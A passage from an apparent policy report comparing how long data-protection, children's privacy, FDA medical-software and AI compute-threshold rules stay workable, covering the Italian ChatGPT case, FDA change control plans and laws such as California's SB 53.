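The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft the board adopted on 7 July, accept that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In one example, a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not identify anyone by themselves, so whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. But if a shop sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the shop's behalf, the records are personal data for both, because otherwise companies could escape the law by outsourcing.

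The draft guidelines keep the three tests in a refined form and add a simpler method that ignores differences between recipients and errs on the side of caution. Organisations that relied on the 2014 opinion do not have to redo their assessments. The new guidelines are due to replace that opinion once they are final, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the public consultation closed only on 30 October. Regulators will therefore have taken more than five years to replace the opinion, even though it never needed a parliamentary vote.

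The Commission tried a quicker route by writing its reading of the judgment into the Digital Omnibus as a change to the definition of personal data. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) recounts that the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected and the Council rejected the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the text agreed in October keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data. If that holds, the 1995 wording will outlast both the opinion that interpreted it and the Commission's attempt to change it.

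### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when no European law mentioned chatbots. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying customers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading about it in the press. On 30 March, four months after the release, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

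The bug was a fairly minor part of the Garante's case. The regulator's main complaints were that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had no legal ground for training models on it, generated false statements about real people, and did not check whether users were children. These complaints come directly from the GDPR's principles of lawfulness, transparency and accuracy, and from its other general duties.

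OpenAI blocked access from Italy, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, and its executives met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of the month before the service could return. The table groups the main conditions with OpenAI's responses, which the Garante described in its later decision.

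| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a notice |
| Let people object to that use | Added a form for Europeans and an opt-out for users |
| Let people correct false statements about themselves, or have their data deleted if correction is technically impossible | Took requests by form or email and kept researching correction |
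| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training | Switched to "legitimate interest" |
| Ask users their age | Asked for a date of birth, barred under-13s and had older children confirm parental consent |
| Adopt real age checks by the end of September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, that checks identity documents or estimates age from a selfie |
| Run an information campaign, with content agreed in advance | Placed a newspaper interview and notices without the Garante's agreement |

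ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order (Cyprus Mail, *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says*, 2023).

The condition about false statements fitted the technology worst. A company can correct a wrong address in a database, but a language model stores no such entry, and it may invent a criminal record for someone on one occasion and not the next. The Garante allowed for this by accepting deletion as a substitute for correction, but nobody could say exactly what deletion would involve either. Read literally, the principle of accuracy might forbid chatbots that talk about real people. The principle has kept up with AI on this point partly because no regulator has applied it that literally.

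### The fine

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its worldwide revenue in 2023. Of the fine, €9 million was for the lack of a proven legal ground, poor transparency and missing age checks. Another €5.68 million was for the failed information campaign, and €320,000 was for not telling the Garante about the March bug.

The finding on legal grounds depended on one of the GDPR's few additions to the 1995 principles, the requirement that organisations be able to prove that they comply. The Garante could find against OpenAI because the company could not show that it had settled on a legal ground before it started training on personal data. The Garante did not have to show that the training itself was unlawful. OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had not expected such a popular product, and the Garante answered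 that the law also applies before a product succeeds.

By then OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish regulator formally recognised as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante sent the complaint about false statements to the Irish regulator because that problem was ongoing, and continued to handle the breaches it regarded as finished.

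The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The judge considered only which regulator had the power to decide the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. The GDPR does not say what happens if a company acquires a European base mid-case, so she relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case passes to the new lead regulator if no final decision has been made.

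*Establish, Then Escape?*, by legal scholars of the AI-Regulation Chair, a research group, points out that Ireland may have no power over ChatGPT's launch either, because its power comes from OpenAI's Irish base, which did not exist at the time. If so, nobody can punish those breaches. A dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer without a European base. By the same reasoning, it could end every pending case by opening an office in Europe and having it recognised a month before the first fine. The scholars think the question may have to go to the Court of Justice.

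### Two years to an opinion on AI models

While the Italian case went on, other regulators reached different views on basic points. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not contain personal data, so storing one would fall outside the GDPR. Italy's Garante treated inaccurate output about people as a breach. Ireland's regulator, which supervises most of the large American technology companies, asked the EDPB for a common answer that September.

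The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, just over two years after ChatGPT's release. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* lists the questions Ireland had asked: when a model counts as anonymous, whether developers can rely on legitimate interest, what people can reasonably expect, and what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully. Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. A company that relies on it must have a lawful purpose, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it.

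The EDPB did not adopt Hamburg's view. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant, and national regulators have to judge this model by model. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that the likelihood of extraction has to be considered in light of the 2014 opinion on anonymisation. The first Europe-wide guidance on AI models therefore relied on a ten-year-old document that the board was already planning to replace.

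The opinion confirmed that legitimate interest can justify training a model, again depending on the facts. Perhaps surprisingly, it also held that if a developer broke the law in training a model but the finished model really is anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use, according to summary slides by the EDPB (2025). In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the explicit confirmation on legitimate interest but thought companies were only "partway" to practical solutions.

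Much of the text that developers train AI models on comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages. The EDPB published draft guidelines on scraping in July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October, according to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* (2026). Four years after ChatGPT's release, developers who want to know whether they may train on a scraped forum still have no final guidance from the board.

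The Council would now settle part of this by statute. Cornelißen reports that a new article in its version of the GDPR would expressly allow companies to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Many developers already rely on that ground, but its use has been legally disputed. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) sees the Council's position as often favouring the use of data at the expense of privacy. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports that campaign groups call the article a blanket permission and that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

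A precise rule becomes worthwhile at roughly this point, because every developer needs to know whether it may train on public posts, and the answer does not depend on how capable the next model is. That does not mean the Council has chosen the right answer.

### Quick orders and slow answers

The best evidence for principles-based regulation is how quickly it let regulators act. The Garante needed no new statute to act against a product that EU lawmakers had not anticipated, and within a month it had obtained changes for users across Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives two more examples from Ireland. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, a better way to object and technical safeguards.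 In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently.

All three cases ended in agreement under pressure, which leaves other companies unsure what the law requires. According to the Forum's article, the only final decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI was the Italian fine, which no longer stands. Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. A joint task force published a report in May 2024 with only preliminary views, and none of the other regulators has issued a decision about the launch period.

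Some of the speed came from the Garante's emergency power to halt processing before it had proved anything, rather than from the principles. A regulator with the same principles but no such power would have sent OpenAI a questionnaire, and the Garante's own request for information, sent on 4 April, was not answered until 19 May. The order was also blunt. For four weeks Italians could not use a service that remained available in France under the same regulation.

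Broad wording is probably only part of the reason enforcement has been weak. A court overturned the Italian fine on OpenAI because of a rule about jurisdiction. In the same month a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, largely agreeing that Amazon had broken the GDPR but finding that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Neither court found the principles too vague to apply. But broad duties probably did slow the Italian case, since the Garante had to gather evidence and argue about each one. It took 19 months to move from its emergency order to a fine, and during that time, in February 2024, OpenAI acquired its Irish base. If the breach had been as easy to establish as a cookie stored without consent, the Garante might have reached a decision before then.

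For AI law, this suggests giving a regulator broad duties and the power to issue temporary orders, and specifying in the statute which regulator keeps a case when a company moves. It also suggests setting a deadline for guidance. Most of the two years passed before anyone asked the EDPB for its opinion. Once Ireland did, the EDPB answered in little more than three months because the GDPR sets a time limit for such requests.

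### The American children's privacy rule

The United States took a different approach for children. In 1998 Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers websites aimed at children under 13 and other websites that know a user is under 13. These sites need a parent's consent before collecting a child's "personal information". Congress listed the main kinds, such as names and email addresses, let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) add others, and left the details to an FTC rule, which took effect in April 2000.

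Under the first version of the rule, a number stored in a cookie counted as personal information only if a company had connected it to information that identified the child. Advertisers could soon follow children by their cookies without knowing their names. In 2010 the FTC began reviewing the rule early because of smartphones and social networks. The revised version, in force from July 2013, also covered location, photographs, video, recordings of a child's voice, and cookies and other identifiers that recognise a child over time and across websites. Under the revised rule, Google paid $170 million in 2019 to settle allegations that YouTube had used such identifiers to target advertisements at children without their parents' consent.

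The FTC opened another early review in July 2019, again citing the speed of technological change. It published the revised rule in April 2025, adding biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and face templates. The FTC explained that a company needs separate parental consent to share a child's data with others for training AI.

European regulators could treat a tracking cookie or a voiceprint as personal data under the 1995 definition, while the FTC had to add each to its list of personal information. American companies knew exactly what was on that list, but Europeans were still litigating the meaning of "identifiable" in 2025.

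In the next table, the date of the first clear evidence of trouble is when officials proposed changing the provision or announced that they would reconsider it.

| Provision | Start | First clear evidence | Replacement | Working life | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection principles | October 1998 | None yet | Not needed | At least 28 years | None |
| Notifying regulators, EU | October 1998 | January 2012 | May 2018 | 13 years 3 months | 6 years 4 months |
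| Consent for cookies, EU | May 2011 | January 2017 | None yet | 5 years 8 months | Nearly 10 years so far |
| Anonymisation opinion, EU | April 2014 | March 2021 | Still in draft | 6 years 11 months | Over 5 years so far |
| Children's data, first US version | April 2000 | April 2010 | July 2013 | 10 years | 3 years 3 months |
| Children's data, second US version | July 2013 | July 2019 | June 2025 | 6 years | 5 years 11 months |

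The 28-year figure slightly overstates how well the principles have lasted, because regulators have avoided the hardest question about accuracy. The figure for notification also overstates how well it lasted, since businesses were asking for relief from it by 2003.

Delegating the detail to an agency did not guarantee quick revisions. The second American revision took almost six years, partly because the FTC received more than 175,000 comments and waited over four years before proposing a text. The FCA raised its limit for contactless payments in five weeks, but it was changing one number, and the industry wanted the change.

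The FTC could not change the age limit because the statute sets it. The law has excluded teenagers since 1998, before social networks were built for them. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill that would have extended the protections to everyone under 17, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended.

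## US regulation of medical software

The FTC has to revise its children's privacy rule through formal rulemaking, which helps explain why the second revision took almost six years. For software, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mostly uses guidance to fill in a legal standard that Congress wrote in 1976. It can replace this guidance without amending any regulation.

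In 1976 Congress sorted medical devices into three classes according to how much control each needs to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Makers of class I devices, such as bandages, mainly have to register with the FDA, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, whose makers usually need clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before they can sell them. Most AI products are in class II. Their makers generally use the 510(k) process, in which they show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If no comparable device exists, the maker can file a De Novo request. The FDA then reviews the device and writes conditions, called special controls, that also bind makers of similar devices later.

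Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, put the total above 1,600 in September. Radiology has more of these devices than any other specialty.

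A software company can learn very little from the phrase "reasonable assurance" about what to send the FDA, so the agency explains in guidance what its reviewers want to see. Companies may use any other method that satisfies the statute, but most follow the guidance because it is the safest way to get through review. The FDA normally publishes a draft and takes comments before it significantly changes guidance, but it can issue minor updates immediately.

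### How long each guidance lasted

The FDA marks each new version of a guidance document with the date of the one it replaces, which makes it easy to measure how long each version lasted. The table covers the four documents that have mattered most to software companies. They deal with mobile medical apps, cybersecurity, clinical decision support (software that advises doctors), and the paperwork for software in a device.

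| Guidance | Issued | Replaced | Lasted | Main reason for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software paperwork | 11 May 2005 | 14 June 2023 | 18 years 1 month | Technology |
| Mobile apps, first version | 25 September 2013 | 9 February 2015 | 1 year 4 months | Policy |
| Mobile apps, second version | 9 February 2015 | 27 September 2019 | 4 years 8 months | Statute |
| Mobile apps, third version | 27 September 2019 | 28 September 2022 | 3 years | Policy |
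| Cybersecurity, first version | 2 October 2014 | 27 September 2023 | 9 years | Technology |
| Cybersecurity, second version | 27 September 2023 | 27 June 2025 | 1 year 9 months | Statute |
| Cybersecurity, third version | 27 June 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 7 months | New regulation |
| Decision support | 28 September 2022 | 6 January 2026 | 3 years 3 months | Policy |

The median lifetime of versions no longer in force is a little over three years. Two of the four current versions have already lasted longer than that, so the typical lifetime is probably somewhat above this median.

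Technology was the main reason for only two of the eight replacements. In June 2023 the FDA (2023) replaced its guidance on software documentation, which predated app stores, cloud computing and most medical uses of machine learning, and described the new version as an update to its thinking. Three months later it replaced its first cybersecurity guidance, citing more frequent and more severe threats to connected devices (FDA, 2023).

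The mobile apps guidance changed mostly to stay consistent with other documents. *2019 FDA Guidance* (2019), from the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's explanation that the 2015 version matched new guidance on systems that store and transfer device data, and the 2019 version reflected the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some software from the FDA's control. The 2022 version came out on the same day as the final guidance on decision support. The June 2025 version of the cybersecurity guidance was the first to implement a statute from December 2022, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The FDA replaced it seven months later to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who handle regulatory submissions.

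The two documents that technology made outdated lasted nine and eighteen years, while the other six lasted a median of under two and a half. The FDA was therefore quickest to replace guidance when Congress or its own leadership had changed course. The two longer-lasting documents didn't necessarily work well for all that time. The FDA published a draft replacement for the 2014 cybersecurity guidance in 2018, the year after the WannaCry ransomware attack disabled hospital computers in several countries, and another in 2022. By the definitions used here, the 2014 version had a working life of four years and a repair time of almost five. It was seven pages long, and the 2022 draft was 53, according to Innolitics' *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023).

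Congress fixed part of the problem in December 2022 with a statute on medical devices that can connect to the internet. Their makers must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity and submit a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after sale. Congress again wrote a broad duty and left the detail to guidance, but cybersecurity is now a legal requirement for these devices, not just a recommendation.

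The FDA's decision support guidance shows the disadvantage of being easy to change. The Cures Act exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets four criteria, including that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. A doctor can check a drug interaction warning by looking up the two drugs, but can't retrace how a neural network reached a risk score. The FDA published drafts explaining the criteria in 2017 and 2019, but didn't publish the final version until September 2022, almost six years after the Act became law.

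The final version was stricter than the second draft. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, it might require FDA authorisation for many kinds of software that the draft would have left alone. The law firm Covington (2026) recounts that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that some of the conditions had no clear basis in the statute. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed them. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the new text does not mention AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

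A company that designed a product around the 2019 draft had to reconsider it in 2022 and again in 2026, although the statute had not changed. Some of that instability comes from letting an agency whose leaders change with the president interpret the statute. An AI law that lets an agency update its details quickly would have the same weakness unless the legislature required the agency to give reasons and consult first.

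### Software that changes after clearance

Under the 1976 system, the FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, a problem that no guidance could fix. A maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in its intended use. This suits a hip implant, whose design might change every few years.

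It suits software much less well, and AI least of all. A program that finds fractures on X-rays, for example, may have learned from images taken on one manufacturer's machines. When a hospital buys machines from another manufacturer, the program may start to miss fractures. The company could retrain it on images from the new machines, but retraining can alter its answers on every patient, so the company would probably have to apply to the FDA again. Reviews take months, so a company that retrained its program every quarter would often have to submit a new version before the FDA had finished reviewing the last. Many companies therefore "locked" their models and sold them unchanged. As a result, a rule meant to protect patients could keep a worse version of a program in use.

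The FDA acknowledged this problem in 2017. It first tried to solve it by assessing software companies, so that it could spend less time on each product, and then began to authorise planned changes in advance.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA began the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in July 2017 to test whether companies that had shown they built software carefully, and that monitored their products in use, could receive a shorter review for each product. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA kept the number below ten because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it can collect the same information from ten or more people or companies.

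FDA staff visited the companies, met their engineers and managers, and looked at how they tested software and handled complaints. They collected 250 indicators and measurements, such as how often a company had to withdraw an update, and sorted them into nine categories. They also used applications the FDA had already decided to test whether an appraisal of the company could replace part of the paperwork. Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report, but summaries in between raised more questions than they answered.

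The FDA then tried the method on new products, but only through De Novo requests, and few of the nine companies had a suitable device. The special controls were a bigger obstacle, because any controls the FDA wrote around its appraisal of one participant would also apply to every later device that was substantially equivalent, including those from companies it had never appraised. The FDA also could not require participants to provide information beyond what the statute already required.

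The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that the approach was not practical under its existing powers and that a new one would need legislation. At least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority and felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

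The pilot stopped mainly for legal reasons, so it doesn't prove that regulators can't judge developers, but its practical findings are discouraging. The FDA had avoided fixing criteria too early, and the first appraisals were too vague to support decisions. The agency concluded that even a good company could not be given a blanket exemption from separate checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for its moderate-risk devices, and that these checks mattered more for high-risk and novel devices.

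This matters for Schuett and colleagues' proposal to begin AI regulation with principles, which depends on regulators being better at judging companies than at writing rules. FDA staff had five years, access to willing companies and long experience of medical devices, but still found it hard to turn what they learned into a consistent method. They would probably have done better with a larger sample and the power to demand data, which an AI statute could provide.

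### Authorising changes in advance

The FDA's second solution is the predetermined change control plan. A company describes the changes it expects to make to its software and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the process for AI in detail:

1. The company lists the specific changes it plans. They can include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from new machines, or improving results for a particular group of patients already covered by the authorisation. The company also states how often it will update the software, whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
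2. It writes a protocol for making and testing each change. The protocol covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and release the update. It includes the score that the new version must reach. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.
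4. The FDA reviews all this as part of the application for the device. If it is satisfied, it authorises the device and the plan together. If the plan has faults that the company can't resolve, the FDA may still authorise the device without it.
5. The company makes a change, runs the tests and keeps a record. If the new version passes, the company can release it without asking the FDA again, and updates the instructions so that users know what has changed.

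One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The company wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the original version catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The company must then show that the retrained version raises significantly fewer false alarms and, allowing for chance variation in the test, still catches at least 88% of emergencies.

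The FDA's examples also show where a plan stops:

| Software | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to cut false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
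| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator example is strict because the authorisation no longer covered a planned change once the company had to judge the results against a different measure of the right answer. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can ask a court to seize it or stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission too.

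When another company claims that its device is equivalent to one with a plan, Congress requires it to compare its device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates that the FDA had never examined could become the standard for new products.

Under a change control plan, the company writes a precise rule for its own product, the FDA checks it, and the rule then binds the company. Nobody has to write one accuracy threshold for all medical AI, so a threshold that becomes outdated affects only one product. In terms of the earlier cost comparison, the company pays most of *F*, the cost of drafting each rule. The FDA has to review each plan but not each change.

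The approach works only for changes that a company can name and test beforehand. The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of changes, and it will consider plans for automatic updates but treats them as more complex. It also believes that most changes to a device's intended conditions or patients would be too hard to assess in advance.

### How long the plans took, and who uses them

| Date | Step |
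|---|---|
| April 2019 | The FDA suggests the plans in a discussion paper. |
| January 2021 | It promises to develop them in an action plan for AI. |
| 29 December 2022 | Congress authorises them for devices in general. |
| 3 April 2023 | The FDA publishes draft guidance for AI. |
| 4 December 2024 | It publishes the final guidance. |
| 18 August 2025 | It replaces the guidance with a new version. |

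The FDA took five years and eight months to go from discussion paper to final guidance. By the dates in Yoo (2025), a new version replaced that guidance just over eight months later but kept the same three-part plan. Counting this shorter period as a ninth interval would lower the median for FDA software guidance to exactly three years.

Companies could seek authorisation for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) before the final guidance, because the statute already allowed the FDA to authorise them, but few have done so. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both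 counts were right, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, so the two studies probably used different methods to identify devices or plans.

Dabek and colleagues called this a missed opportunity but did not identify the cause. Some companies may rarely retrain their models, and others may find it easier to submit a new 510(k) when they need one than to predict their changes years ahead. Some of the published summaries are also incomplete. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the company would notify users, so a hospital can't always find out what a supplier may change.

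At least one company has updated its software in this way. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, and the FDA authorised it, along with its plan, through the De Novo process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, on patients whose data the company had not used for training, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

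### The European guidance

EU legislators put more of the detail in the law itself. Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The maker then needs a certificate from an independent testing body. Under the previous law, many makers could certify such software themselves.

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national regulators, published guidance on how to classify software in October 2019 and first revised it in June 2025. That interval, five years and eight months, is longer than six of the eight American intervals. The committee can add examples and explain terms, but it can't put a product in a lower class than Rule 11 requires. Only legislators can do that, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that they soften the rule.

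The EU uses the AI Act to regulate medical software that keeps learning, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. As in the US, a company can have changes assessed in advance, although the EU has postponed the Act's duties for AI in regulated products.

### Generative AI

Almost all the devices on the FDA's list do one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke on a scan. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March the agency had given "breakthrough" status to an application from RecovryAI that patients use directly. This status gives the company more help from the FDA during development but doesn't permit it to sell the product.

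On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI with 26 questions about risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The FDA proposes to assess a product's risk by how strongly it steers its user towards an action, or whether it acts by itself, and by how much harm a wrong answer could do (Covington, 2026). A chatbot that explains a diet sheet would rank low on both criteria, while an agent that adjusts insulin doses would rank high.

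Testing is a harder problem. The FDA's usual method is to run a device on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive and check the outputs. In a passage quoted by RAPS, the agency concedes that the range of possible inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for this to be practical. Wang and colleagues identified the same difficulty for general-purpose models. It also undermines change control plans, because a company can't promise that an update will pass a test that nobody knows how to design.

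Companies may use one language model to grade another. The change control guidance sets no thresholds for whether such a judge is good enough, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). The FDA suggests in its discussion paper that the judge should be independent, but doesn't specify what evidence a company needs if a judge model chose the update.

Many medical products will also rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which may change or retire the model on its own schedule. The device maker is then responsible for changes it didn't plan. The FDA asked whether developers of such models could file confidential information directly with the agency in a device master file, which device makers could refer to without seeing. A master file would help the FDA understand the model, but it wouldn't by itself oblige the developer to keep an old version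 available.

The paper isn't even draft guidance. On the accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that it is changing no policy and takes no position on whether it would need new legal powers. The consultation closed on 19 October with more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. If the FDA takes as long as it did with change control plans, final guidance will arrive in April 2032.

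Until then the FDA can authorise or refuse individual products under the 1976 standard, so generative AI devices are still regulated. But according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), an FDA pilot lets companies provide such devices to patients first and prove their safety later. If that is right, the pilot is a far bigger change than anything in the discussion paper.

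The statute's definition of a device may be the weaker part because it depends on what the maker intends. The developer of a general chatbot can say that it doesn't intend to diagnose anyone, even though people describe their symptoms to the chatbot. A company that sells a narrow symptom checker may therefore need the FDA's authorisation, while the developer of a far more widely used chatbot that gives much the same advice does not.

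The next table dates the first clear evidence of trouble to when the FDA proposed replacing the existing approach or acknowledged that the approach did not suit software.

| Provision | Start | First clear evidence | Replacement | Working life | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | May 1976 | None yet | Not needed | At least 50 years | None |
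| New submission for each significant change | August 1977 | July 2017 | December 2022 | 39 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months |
| Guidance on software paperwork | May 2005 | November 2021 | June 2023 | 16 years 6 months | 1 year 7 months |
| First cybersecurity guidance | October 2014 | October 2018 | September 2023 | 4 years | 4 years 11 months |

The fifty-year figure is a little generous, because most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA mainly compares a product with an older one. The submission rule is also only partly fixed while so few companies have a plan.

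## Computing-power thresholds in AI laws

Under a change control plan, each medical software company proposes its own numbers and the FDA checks them. Legislators who want to regulate the most capable general-purpose models need a less tailored rule, because they first have to decide which models the law covers. Since 2023, many have used a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

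A computing-power threshold is the purest prescriptive rule in AI law, because it depends only on whether training took more than a stated number of operations, and nobody has to judge whether the model is dangerous. The operations are called FLOP (floating-point operations), and each is a single calculation such as a multiplication. To count them, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A developer running 25,000 of them at 40% of that speed performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ in 12 days and 10²⁶ in 116 days. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each (an illustrative price), the 12-day run costs about $14 million and the 116-day run about $140 million.

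### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators mostly care about what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers can't be sure of this until they have trained and tested the model. Well before then, they know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to book the chips. Compute is also easy to count, and an inspector can check it against a company's records. Until 2024 it seemed a reasonable proxy for capability, since developers had improved their models largely by using more of it.

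*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Developers above the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results would help decide which precautions they must take. Schuett and colleagues also use compute as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that the governor commissioned, adds that policymakers should be able to change both the threshold and the measure when they stop working.

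The specific thresholds have little scientific basis. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of the 2024 California bill that used this threshold wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | What happened |
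|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training and safety tests | President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ and $100 million in computing costs | Safety plans and a duty of reasonable care | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Export controls on the model itself | The Biden administration published it in January 2025, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. |
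| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties | The duties have applied since August 2025. |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety disclosures and incident reports | Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. |

The two federal measures ended because the presidency changed hands, so they provide little evidence of how quickly the threshold became outdated. SB 53 is a better test. The California Department of Technology sets out its definitions, under which a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large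 frontier developer". Large frontier developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international rules and finds that they are more alike in what they require than in whom they cover.

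### What Anthropic disclosed

When SB 53 was new, the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that computing advances and heavy investment could push more models over the law's computing-power threshold, including models from developers the law was not aimed at.

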